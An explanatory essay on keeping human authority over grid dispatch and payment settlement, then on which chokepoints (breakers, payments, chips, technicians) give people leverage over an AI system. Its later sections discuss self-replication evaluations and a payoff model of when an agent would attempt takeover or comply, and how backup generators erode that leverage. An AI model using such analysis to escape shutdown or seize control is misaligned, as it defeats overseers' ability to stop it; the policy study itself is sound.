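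The operators still had the legal authority to run the grid, but they could no longer control it from their computers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They ran parts of the network manually for months afterwards.

A breaker with a handle reserves control for humans through its physical design. The attackers could send commands to it and destroy the equipment that carried commands from the control room, but they could not stop a technician on site from operating it by hand. The companies also still employed people who knew how to operate substations without computers. A more automated utility with fewer crews might have taken longer to recover from the same attack, so keeping manual operation available means paying for people and equipment that the utility rarely needs.

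Crews could restore about 30 substations by hand in an evening, but might have needed days for 3,000. No crew could replace automatic generation control, which adjusts many generators every few seconds. If an AI system took over that task and then failed, people would need simpler software to replace it.

### Where AI has entered the control room

Automated programs now dispatch power by solving a mathematical problem that engineers have written out in full. The same inputs normally give the same answer, and most of these programs are not AI in the usual sense. AI is used mainly for forecasts and advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that learn from data and give operators insights and recommendations in real time, so they can decide faster at critical moments. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* uses AI agents to run the many separate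 simulations engineers need to check whether the grid could survive a failure.

In 2025, California's grid operator began a trial of a tool built on large language models that reads requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance, looks for anomalies and recommends next steps. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that "operators will retain final decision authority" and that the AI's suggestions will remain advisory. This clearly reserves the final decision for humans, but it is a company's description of one trial, and the company can change the arrangement.

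The tool can also affect the grid without making a final decision. Suppose two requests would together take both lines into a city out of service on the same day, and the tool misses the conflict. An operator who relies on its check might approve both. The operator would have made the decision, just as an officer does when approving a strike based on an AI-written summary.

The EU-funded AI4REALNET project is developing AI assistants for the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. In September 2025, China's planning and energy agencies called for at least five specialised large AI models to be in deep use by 2027 across industries that include power grids, generation, coal and oil. This target encourages grid companies to find uses for AI, but it does not settle who makes the final decisions in a control room.

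The clearest proposal to keep AI out of some decisions comes from cybersecurity agencies. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American agency CISA and partners from six other countries, covers the systems that run physical equipment such as power stations and dams. It tells owners to limit AI's active control of such equipment "without a human in the loop". It also says AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models are unreliable and can generate false information.

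"Limit" is weaker than "prohibit", and the guidance isn't binding. Neither is NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, which discusses AI mainly as support for operators. CISA also recommends that any process that uses AI be able to revert to "traditional automation or manual" operation. Allowing traditional automation is sensible for a grid, because a human fallback would be impossible in the 2.3 seconds after a power station fails.

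CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. They suggest training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they can see and hear, which could have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some of these systems. Any AI system intended as a *safety component* in the supply of electricity is high-risk under the Act, and its developer must design it so that people can understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The people overseeing the system must also stay aware of automation bias. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

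A human on the loop, who supervises without approving each action, would be enough for all of this, provided that the person could really intervene. That standard suits dispatch better than relays, because a stop button is of little use for a decision that is over in two seconds.

The Act may also miss the systems that matter most. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people directly but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that detects overheating transformers would fit that description, but one that ran dispatch might not, because the grid could not function without dispatch. An operator could therefore argue that the more it relies on an AI system, the less the rule applies. A court might well reject that argument because a dispatch failure endangers people, but the text partly supports the operator. Conventional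 dispatch programs probably fall outside the Act altogether because they don't count as AI.

An amendment that entered into force in July moved the start date for these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, giving companies 16 more months to prepare, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The shutdown clause Montana dropped

Montana came close to adopting a stronger rule. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced in January 2025, was mainly intended to protect people's right to own and use computers from government restrictions. It originally also required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The governor signed a different version on 16 April.

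| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system that controls critical infrastructure, wholly or partly | Only "critical" AI systems that do so |
| Return to human control | The operator must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Fallback without the AI | The operator must have one and test it, and must review the plan every year | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework |

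The Montana Legislature's records list the bill's own sponsor, Zolnikov, as the person who requested the amendment. MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, says in *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* that the amendment softened the rules, which understates the change. Under the Montana Legislature's final text, the operator writes the policy after putting the AI system into use, with no deadline. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough. The version now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), has the same wording.

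A system is "critical" only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. The Act also exempts systems that carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. An AI tool that summarised alarms for an operator might therefore be exempt, even though its failure could leave the operator as uninformed as FirstEnergy's were.

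The original clause did not define a "reasonable" time or specify how often the operator had to test the fallback, and neither version set a penalty. Returning to human control within ten minutes would be quick for economic dispatch but too slow for a failure that spreads in seconds. But a test could have shown whether the operator still had the staff and equipment to run the facility without AI, which a written policy cannot.

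The dropped clause is easy to miss, and Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* still captions the bill as requiring shutdowns of AI-controlled infrastructure. Losing the clause probably matters little for Montana's main transmission grid, where NERC's standards still require certified operators. It could matter more for local facilities that those standards do not cover.

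## Payment settlement: which transfers humans still approve

Delaying a payment by ten minutes rarely does as much harm as delaying a power station's response by the same amount, so banks could have people check many more transfers than they do. The main obstacle is the number of transfers. People have mostly kept control of the steps around settlement: approving payments, setting limits, investigating exceptions, deciding who may use the system and shutting it down.

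### From a company's instruction to the central bank's books

Suppose a British company buys an office building for £20 million and pays through CHAPS, the Bank of England's system for high-value sterling payments.

1. One employee enters the payment and, at most large companies, a second approves it.
2. Software at the company's bank checks that the money is there, that the payment is within the company's limit and that the recipient is not under sanctions. It also looks for signs of fraud. Bank staff usually see the payment only if a check raises a question or the bank's own rules require their approval.
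3. The bank sends an instruction over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries messages between banks.
4. If the bank has marked the payment as urgent and has enough money in its account at the Bank of England, the payment settles at once. If it is not urgent, it joins a queue.
5. Software takes £20 million from that account and adds it to the account of the seller's bank.
6. The seller's bank credits the seller.

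The fifth step is settlement, which nobody approves. The payment can't be reversed after this step, because CHAPS payments are irrevocable, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement*. If the company discovers a minute later that a fraudster entered the payment, its bank can only ask the other bank to return the money.

The queue in the fourth step reduces how much money banks need to keep in their accounts. The Bank of England's *Liquidity Saving Mechanism user guide* explains that algorithms periodically look for groups of queued payments that roughly offset each other and settle them together. Suppose bank A owes B £50 million, B owes C £50 million and C owes A £45 million. If A had to pay first, it would need £50 million. If all three payments settle together, A needs only £5 million, and B and C need nothing.

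Payments wait in this queue for about eight minutes on average. Staff at the sending bank can use that time to mark a payment as urgent, but the algorithm matches amounts and does not check whether a payment is sensible.

T2, the equivalent system for the euro, also rejects payments without human judgement. At the end of the day, it rejects any payment that has not settled because it contains an error, exceeds the sender's limit or lacks funds. The European Central Bank's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that T2 rejected an average of between 4 and 74 payments a day, depending on the month. A few were very large, and in August 2025 unsettled payments averaged €39.5 billion a day, mainly because of problems or errors at the banks that sent them.

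| Human authority | Who holds it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The payer's staff and sometimes the bank's | One payment |
| Limits | Banks and their customers, in advance | Any payment above the limit |
| Exceptions | Fraud and compliance staff | A payment that software has flagged |
| Access | Central banks, network operators and governments | Every payment by one bank |
| Shutdown | The system's operator | Every payment |

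The last two powers are broad. CHAPS has just over 30 direct participants, and several thousand other institutions access it through them, so removing one participant can affect many others.

Shutting down a payment system is also less destructive than shutting down a grid. The Bank of England's *Average daily RTGS settlement volumes* records that a technical problem kept the settlement system closed until 12.20 pm on 14 August 2023. On 18 July 2024 a fault at SWIFT stopped CHAPS for about four hours, and the Bank kept the system open about 90 minutes longer than usual. On both days, every payment that banks had submitted still settled. These were accidents, but they suggest that officials who suspected a flood of false orders could halt settlement for a morning without lasting damage. A halt of several days would be much worse, since banks rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones.

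### A million transfers at thirty seconds each

Reviewing a million transfers a day at 30 seconds each would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

T2 is smaller. In 2025 it settled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day, worth €1,932.8 billion, so the same 30-second review would need about 450 people. If each reviewer cost €100,000 a year, the review would add roughly 40 cents to each payment, which is affordable. It is less clear what a reviewer could learn in 30 seconds, and a more careful review quickly becomes impractical.

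| Payments reviewed in T2 | Number a day | Reviewers at 30 seconds each | Reviewers at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 431,067 | About 450 | About 9,000 |
| Only those above €1 million | About 39,700 | About 41 | About 830 |

A €1 million threshold would put most of the value settled in T2 under human review, even though only 9.2 per cent of payments exceed it. More than 70 per cent of T2 payments are for €50,000 or less. Even if every payment below the threshold were as large as its size band allows, the unreviewed payments would total about €105 billion a day, or 5 per cent of the value settled. Most CHAPS payments are also small. According to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*, 94 per cent are for £1 million or less, and half are for less than £4,668.

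The threshold works less well against someone who knows about it. A thief could split €99 million into 100 payments of €990,000, and no reviewer would see any of them. A bank's software can add up payments to the same recipient, but the thief can use more recipients. Even a single false transfer below the threshold, such as one of €500,000, could ruin a small company.

Payers may also move to a system with different rules. In February 2022 Faster Payments, the British instant system, raised its transfer limit from £250,000 to £1 million. According to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Instant Payments Network Policy Adjustment Triggers Migration Away from Hgih-Value Settlement* (2026), a Bank of England working paper by James Duffy and James Sanders found that this led to a noticeable shift away from CHAPS, the high-value system. They did not study human review, but a review that delayed payments in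 only one system would give payers a similar reason to switch.

Instant payments settle too quickly for such a review. EU law gives banks ten seconds to complete an instant payment in euros. The ECB's instant system settled about 2.7 million of these a day in 2025, with an average value of about €800. People can set limits beforehand and investigate afterwards, but only software can check a payment while it is being processed.

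### The BIS test of an AI cash manager

A bank can settle a payment only if it has money in its central bank account. Each morning, its cash managers decide how much to set aside, at a cost, and during the day they choose which payments to delay. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose AI model could make these decisions. They gave OpenAI's o3 three written scenarios and repeated each one ten times.

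In the first scenario, the bank has $10 and owes two ordinary payments of $1, and an urgent payment of $10 might arrive next. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. In the second, the bank has $10, owes $1 and $2, and has a 90 per cent chance of receiving $2 and a 50 per cent chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment later. The model sent only the $1 payment in nine of the ten runs. In the third, the model had to decide how much to set aside for three periods of uncertain payments, and it chose $5 eight times.

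Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the model closely follows the practices of prudent cash managers and that banks could automate such routine tasks. But their repeated runs measure how consistently the model answers, and some of its consistent answers are questionable.

In a variation of the first scenario, the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5 per cent, and the model still held back both payments every time. Holding them delays $2 for certain, while sending them has a 0.5 per cent chance of delaying $10, or 5 cents on average. Unless more money is likely to arrive, holding them makes sense only if delaying an urgent dollar is over 40 times as bad as delaying an ordinary one.

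In the second scenario, sending the $2 payment would have been better than sending the $1 payment. If the expected $2 arrived, the bank would still have the full $10. If it did not arrive, the bank would be short whichever payment it sent. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the model's choice was not fully optimal.

The $5 in the third scenario was a sensible amount, but the model's reasoning was wrong. It put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045 per cent, assuming that two incoming payments would both have to fail. One failure would leave the bank unable to cover the urgent payment, and the chance of that was about 1.8 per cent, 40 times higher. A manager who approved the recommendation after reading the model's summary would have made a good decision while badly underestimating the risk.

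A ChatGPT agent also filled in an online multiple-choice form by itself. Some questions described suspicious orders, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human intervention on these. That is encouraging, but the form prompted the agent by offering "verify" and "flag" as answers, which a real payment queue would not do.

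Aldasoro and Desai want to keep a human in the loop, particularly for high-stakes decisions. They warn that AI may cope badly with events unlike its training data, and they share CISA's concern that staff may lose their skills. They do not propose barring AI from authorising payments. Their scale of possible roles for AI runs from a tool that only raises alerts to an agent that manages payments from start to finish with minimal oversight. In the working paper they asked whether AI could "perform" these tasks, which they changed to "assist with" in the later journal version.

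They tested one agent that considered only its own bank's costs. If ten banks used the same cautious model, each might hold back payments while it waited for money from the other nine. A person at each bank could approve each delay as prudent, and payments would still stop across the system. Preventing that requires someone with authority over the whole system, such as a central bank that can lend to the banks or tell them to start paying.

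### Rules for AI agents that pay

Financial authorities had begun to address AI agents by 2025, though mostly in general terms. That August, US Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller said that agents which plan and carry out several steps by themselves "appear to be the next wave of AI advancement", but this was a forecast and did not reserve any decisions for people. The same month, a committee of India's central bank recommended that AI support human decisions and defer to human judgement. In November, Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines on managing the risks of AI, including agents.

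The EU AI Act's human oversight duties are more specific, but they probably do not apply to settlement, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in finance covers credit scoring and some insurance pricing, not payments.

European payment law keeps customers more involved by requiring banks to authenticate most electronic payments with two separate factors, such as a password and a phone. Some small and recurring payments are exempt. Like the President's launch code, authentication helps show who gave the order, but not whether that person understood it.

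Companies are building ways for agents to pay without a person approving each purchase. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) expects agents to gain "bounded autonomy", or freedom to act within set limits. Google's AP2 protocol, for example, shows a merchant what the user has authorised the agent to buy. The user chooses the limits and delegates every payment within them. If the limits are $50 per purchase and $500 a day, a website that deceives the agent can take up to $500 in a day before the user notices.

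*AgentBank* (2026) proposes a bank for such agents that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Programs on the blockchain would enforce each owner's spending limits, so an agent could not exceed them by ignoring an instruction. In simulations, pooling the agents' money reduced the idle amount by 52 to 77 per cent compared with giving each agent its own wallet. The paper also measures how quickly agents could exhaust the bank's reserves. Limits on individual agents would not prevent a bank run, because thousands of agents could withdraw money at once while each stayed within its own limit.

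### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016 hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT credentials to send 35 orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of the country's dollar reserves. The orders would have moved about $951 million. American prosecutors later linked the theft to North Korea.

Reuters reported that the New York Fed first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of intermediary banks. The hackers corrected the orders and sent them again, and the Fed paid five, worth $101 million. The orders carried valid credentials, so checking credentials could not reveal the theft.

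Software and people stopped the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million, and luck played a large part. Some of the orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" also appeared on an American sanctions list because of an unrelated shipping company. The match led staff to look more closely, and they found other reasons to suspect the orders.

One of the five orders that the Fed paid was for $20 million to Sri Lanka. The hackers had misspelled "foundation" in the recipient's name as "fandation", and Deutsche Bank, which was passing the money on, reportedly asked about it. That money was returned, but the other four orders sent $81 million to accounts in Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos.

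Most of the people who could have stopped those four payments could not be reached. The hackers struck as the weekend began in Bangladesh, and they had disabled the printer for the bank's SWIFT messages. The Fed sent questions, but nobody in Dhaka answered in time. When staff there discovered the theft, it was the weekend in New York, and the following Monday was a holiday in Manila. On Tuesday the Manila branch released most of the money despite requests to stop it. A court later convicted the branch manager of money laundering.

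A value threshold would have sent these orders to a reviewer, since they averaged about $27 million. But a reviewer with 30 seconds might only have confirmed that the credentials were valid. The better clue was a central bank suddenly sending millions to private individuals in the Philippines. Software that compares each order with the sender's past payments could have detected this, and it is one of the more useful jobs for AI in payments. Someone would still have had to hold the orders and reach Bangladesh Bank by phone, because the hackers controlled its computers.

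### Cutting banks off from SWIFT

Access is a different kind of control because it applies to every payment a bank makes. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states use control over access against each other. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each new member gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use it, can watch what passes through the hub or deny others access. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

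"Weaponized Interdependence" uses SWIFT as one of its main examples of how states can use a network both to gather information and to cut off adversaries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance. In March 2012, after pressure from the United States, the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. Governments made the decision, and SWIFT had to comply because it is based in Belgium, an EU member.

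Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half between 2011 and 2013. Its banks' loss of access to SWIFT cannot explain all of this, because the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened other buyers in the same period. The banks regained access in 2016 after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. This is fairly good evidence that control over access gave the governments leverage, since they could offer to restore something Iran wanted.

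In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying with it. SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks under American pressure, against the wishes of European governments. This reduced C, the value of complying in the payoff inequality, because Iran had complied and lost access anyway. Britain, France and Germany set up a substitute called INSTEX, but it completed only one transaction, for a shipment of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

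After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU agreed with its allies to remove seven Russian banks from SWIFT. Although Europe controlled this chokepoint, the EU initially spared Gazprombank and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, because European countries depended on Russian gas and were still paying for Russian energy through the two banks. The EU removed Sberbank in June.

The exclusions made Russia's foreign trade slower and more expensive but did not end the war. Their effect is hard to separate from that of other measures, especially the freeze on about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Payments within Russia continued, partly because the central bank had started building its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, when Western politicians first discussed cutting Russia off. China had opened a system for payments in yuan in 2015, and Russian companies moved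 much of their trade into that currency.

SWIFT's messages were easier to replace than access to dollars, which few international banks can do without. CHIPS, a private American payment network, settled about $2 trillion a day in 2025, according to the trade publication Payments Dive. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that helped Russia's military industry. Many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, even though they could have received the instructions without SWIFT.

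The same methods would work against an AI system only if it needed payments that people could withhold. A country has to pay for its imports, but Russia still used the eight years between the first public threats of exclusion and the exclusion itself to build a substitute.

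## Which chokepoints give humans leverage over an AI system

An AI system that depended on people for something might prepare a substitute, as Russia did before its banks lost access to SWIFT. Control of a chokepoint therefore gives people leverage over the system only if it passes four tests:

1. The system needs what passes through the point.
2. It can't easily get the same thing elsewhere.
3. People can close the point before the system adapts.
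4. People can afford to keep the point closed for long enough to matter.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The first two tests come from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as B becomes able to get it elsewhere. For example, a home builder depends heavily on a lender if the builder badly wants the house and nobody else will lend the money.

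On this account, power exists within a relationship, so it makes little sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. A utility that can disconnect a data centre has a lot of power over a model that runs only there, but almost none over one that also runs in nine other countries.

Emerson defines power as the amount of resistance it can overcome, so there is a limit to what any threat can achieve. Suppose losing its electricity would lower an AI system's payoff by 30, on the scale of the payoff inequality. To avoid that loss, it might accept a restriction that lowered its payoff by 20, but not one that lowered it by 40.

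Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable and described four changes that would make them more equal. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can come to value what the weaker one provides, or lose its other sources of it, for instance because the weaker parties have joined forces.

All four changes could happen with AI. Engineers could make a model that needs less computing power, or its owner could buy generators. People could come to rely on the model for medical advice, or find that every rival model would stop working if they shut this one down. The first two changes weaken people's control directly, while the other two make that control too damaging to use. None of them requires the AI to scheme, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons for most of them. But Emerson wrote about people and groups,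 so applying his account to an AI system assumes that it has goals it would act to protect.

### Launches, strikes, grids and payments

| Chokepoint | Does an AI system need it? | Could it find a substitute? | Can people act in time? | Can people afford to close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No | Other means of attack | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons release | Only if its goal is to hit targets | Other means of attack | Yes for planned strikes, barely for ship defence | Usually, but not under attack |
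| National grid dispatch | Yes | Partly, with its own generators | Yes | Only briefly |
| Payments | Only if it buys things | Often | Yes, but the effect may be slow | For a few hours |

Reserving nuclear launch authority for humans doesn't give them leverage over an AI system, because no AI system needs a launch to keep running. It is still valuable because it denies AI systems the power to launch nuclear weapons. Governments also give up little by reserving this authority, since no country needs a launch in normal times, and this may be one reason they have been willing to promise it.

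Weapons release is similar, except that officers would have leverage over a system that an army had trained to destroy as many targets as possible. The system would need them to approve its strikes, and they could demand better evidence in return. They would lose this leverage if the system's real aim were to stay in operation, or if it could get approvals by writing more persuasive summaries.

National grid dispatch passes the first test easily, but it affects too many other users. Suppose a data centre uses 1 gigawatt on a grid that supplies 50. Shutting down the whole grid to stop it would also cut off 49 gigawatts of other demand, including homes and hospitals. The data centre might even be among the last places to lose power, because it is more likely than a home to have generators. A government that knew this would hesitate to shut down the grid, which would give an AI system reason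 to doubt the threat.

Payments are a chokepoint for an AI system that buys its own supplies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes AI systems that could earn enough to keep themselves running without human involvement, and presents them as a near-term possibility. People have already experimented with agents that trade or do freelance work for profit. If such an agent rented its computers by the hour, a bank could stop it within hours by freezing its account.

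A freeze would work much more slowly against a large data centre that pays its electricity bill once a month. The agent could also use someone else's account, move to a payment system outside the bank's control, or steal computing power. Companies currently pay for most of what AI systems use, so a freeze would put pressure on the company first.

### A switch for each data centre

A circuit breaker at a data centre's substation is a better chokepoint than the whole grid, because opening it leaves everyone else connected. Texas now requires something close to this for many new sites, although for a different purpose. During the 2021 winter storm, millions of homes lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the new state law could prevent this from happening again.

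The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in force since 20 June 2025, requires the grid operator, ERCOT, to ensure that utilities can cut off large customers when the grid runs short of power. Utilities must install any equipment this requires before they connect the customer. The rule covers sites that connect at transmission voltage (the high voltage used for long-distance lines) after 2025, except for certain critical industrial and natural gas sites. This part of the law does not contain the 75-megawatt threshold that Utility Dive reports, and a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, describes the rule as covering all non-critical sites of this kind.

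Such a switch does well on the third and fourth tests. The equipment is in place before anyone needs it, and the main burden of using it falls on one customer. But the law provides for these cuts only during *firm load shed*, when operators must disconnect customers to keep the grid from collapsing. The equipment would work just as well on a site whose software has become dangerous, but the state would need some other legal authority to use it that way.

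On-site generation is a bigger weakness. Under another part of the law, large sites must disclose backup generators that can supply at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all its other options in an emergency, it can have these sites told to either start their generators or use less power. Both free up electricity for other customers, but only using less power would help someone trying to stop an AI system.

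Suppose a site needs 200 megawatts and has generators for 100, with enough diesel for two days. If the utility disconnects it, half of its computers can keep running. After two days the site needs more diesel, so the chokepoint becomes the fuel lorry, which the police could stop at the gate. If the site used gas turbines instead, the chokepoint would be a pipeline valve. A site with enough solar panels and batteries might have no outside supply that anyone could cut, at least until its equipment broke.

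The Texas law limits one way of bypassing the grid. A large new customer needs the state's approval to connect directly to an existing power station, and the state can make approval conditional on the customer using less power during certain events. But this applies only to stations that had registered as stand-alone generators by September 2025, so a company could still build a new power station together with its data centre.

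The law may also encourage companies to become less dependent on the grid. The law firm McGuireWoods advises that some large sites face a higher risk of being cut off and will need to plan their backup generation accordingly. This is an example of the search for alternatives that Emerson described. The more often utilities use the switch, the more reason a site has to buy generators, so people who want to keep the switch for a real emergency should use it sparingly. A state could also limit how much fuel a site may store, but that would make the site less reliable in ordinary blackouts.

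### Chips and the people who maintain them

Advanced chips are harder to replace than electricity. A large share of them come from Taiwan, as Rendall and colleagues note, and a data centre can't make its own. But a chip keeps working after its supplier stops selling new ones. If 10 per cent of a system's remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have about 59 per cent of its chips after five years.

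Withholding chips would slow an AI system's growth without stopping what it already does. The system might have years to find another supplier or design replacements. People would also have to keep the restriction in place throughout, while companies that wanted chips for harmless purposes lobbied against it. The concentration of chip production in Taiwan is also dangerous, since Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

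Chips matter more for what happens after a takeover, because an AI system's computing power would shrink if it could not run chip factories itself.

Data centres also need people to replace failed parts and repair the cooling. Losing a few chips would hardly matter, but a cooling failure could quickly shut down a hall of computers. If robots can't do these repairs, the technicians have leverage. Organising them is difficult, however, because each can be hired, deceived or replaced separately. A technician who refuses to fix a pump achieves little if a contractor fixes it an hour later.

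AI companies need researchers too. According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. This dependence may not last, since AI systems already write code and run experiments. It also gives researchers leverage only over building the next model, because a company could keep running its current one even if all its researchers resigned.

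### How far current systems depend on their developers

An AI system that could copy itself onto other people's computers would no longer need its developer's data centre or money. The AI Security Institute has tested some of the abilities this would require, using tasks that cover obtaining a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it.

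In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models were best at simplified versions of the early steps of obtaining money and computing power. They struggled with the later steps of copying a model onto new computers and keeping it there.

The institute said that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. It tested each ability separately in an isolated environment, and simulated outside services such as payment processors where it could. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail outside the laboratory. The tests are therefore better evidence that a model still depends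 on its developer than that it doesn't.

Those results are more than a year old. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that success rates in a newer replication test rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. The researchers had chosen poorly defended computers as targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, expected that the size of the models would reveal such copying on a real company's network.

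*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies of replication and called the overall evidence "speculative". One study gave weak evidence that current models can replicate by themselves, and the other gave weak evidence that they can't. Neither showed a model replicating without human help while facing a realistic series of obstacles.

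Smaller models might escape the data centre more easily. Anthropic researchers warned in October 2026 that they could soon spread by themselves across insecure household devices, although current ones are still unreliable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026). A model that fits on a television box would be a nuisance, perhaps a serious one, but presumably much less capable than the largest models, for which data centres still seem hard to replace.

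Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence. They argue that it could spread copies of itself, persuade people to leave it running, or hack into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They think people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent.

If they are right, the third test has a deadline, which gives people and the system each a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Clear public rules about when operators will cut the power might reduce the danger, if the system believed them.

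### Whether a few reserved points are enough

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system turns against them. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

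If AI systems did most of the work that governments and companies now rely on people to do, these institutions would have less reason to look after people. Reserving a few decisions for humans would not restore that reason. Politicians might still vote on every law, but if they relied on AI systems to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones, people would have little influence over the result.

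A data centre's switch could likewise keep working while a state becomes much less likely to use it. Suppose AI companies pay 5 per cent of the state's taxes. Shutting them down for a month would cost the state about 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue, which it could easily bear. If they paid 70 per cent, the same shutdown would cost almost 6 per cent, and the official deciding whether to order it might also depend on AI systems for advice.

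Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's role to serve mostly as stopgaps. Limiting AI's role means giving up some of its benefits, and the more benefits are lost, the stronger the incentive to get around the rules. Countries that keep the rules may also fall behind those that don't. Still, Kulveit and colleagues think stopgaps could be important steps towards something more robust.

A few chokepoints can be enough to give humans leverage over an AI system if they are hard to replace. On Emerson's account, leverage depends on whether the other party can do without you, not on how much of the work you do. If only 200 engineers could repair the machines that make advanced chips, they would have more leverage over an AI system than two million office workers whom it could replace. People could therefore lose most of their jobs and still have leverage if they supplied something essential.

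This reply gives better grounds for thinking that human leverage would survive than that it would be used fairly. The 200 engineers might use their position to raise their own pay, leaving everybody else no better off. Governments of oil states can similarly use oil revenue to keep the loyalty of elites and the army while ignoring most citizens. Broad participation in the economy spreads leverage among millions of people, who would be expensive to buy off. A few chokepoints would protect the public only if the people who controlled them were accountable to it.

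*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. People who control chips or electricity could interrupt that progress, but only while AI was still a small enough part of the economy that they could bear the loss.

### The payoff inequality again

The payoff inequality shows how much difference the tests make. With the original values, the agent gets 60 for complying, 100 for a successful takeover and nothing for a failed one. At a 0.7 chance of success, a takeover attempt has an expected payoff of 70, more than the agent gets for complying, so it makes the attempt.

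Suppose people deny the agent nuclear launch authority. This removes one way to win, but the agent has others, so its chance of success falls only to 0.65. A successful takeover is still worth 100, because the winner doesn't need to launch anything. The attempt is therefore worth 65, which is more than 60. Denial would work better against an agent whose whole plan relied on nuclear weapons. If its chance of success fell to 0.2, the attempt would be worth only 20.

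Suppose instead that the agent runs in data centres with no generators of their own, and people operate both the breakers and the power stations. Operators might disconnect it in time, which lowers its chance of success to 0.6. If it won, it would have trouble keeping the power on without the people it had defeated, so success is worth only 75. The attempt is therefore worth 0.6 × 75 = 45, and the agent complies.

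The agent would comply even if it were sure that nobody would dare to open the breakers. Its chance of success would return to 0.7, but an attempt would be worth only 52.5, because winning would still leave it short of electricity. This part of the leverage comes from the agent's need for people to run the power stations, and it does not require anyone to make a decision. It assumes that the agent could not force or pay people to do that work.

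If the agent's owners then install generators and robots that can fuel and repair them, the agent's chance of success stays at 0.7, but the value of winning rises to 95. An attempt is now worth 0.7 × 95 = 66.5, so the agent no longer has enough reason to comply.

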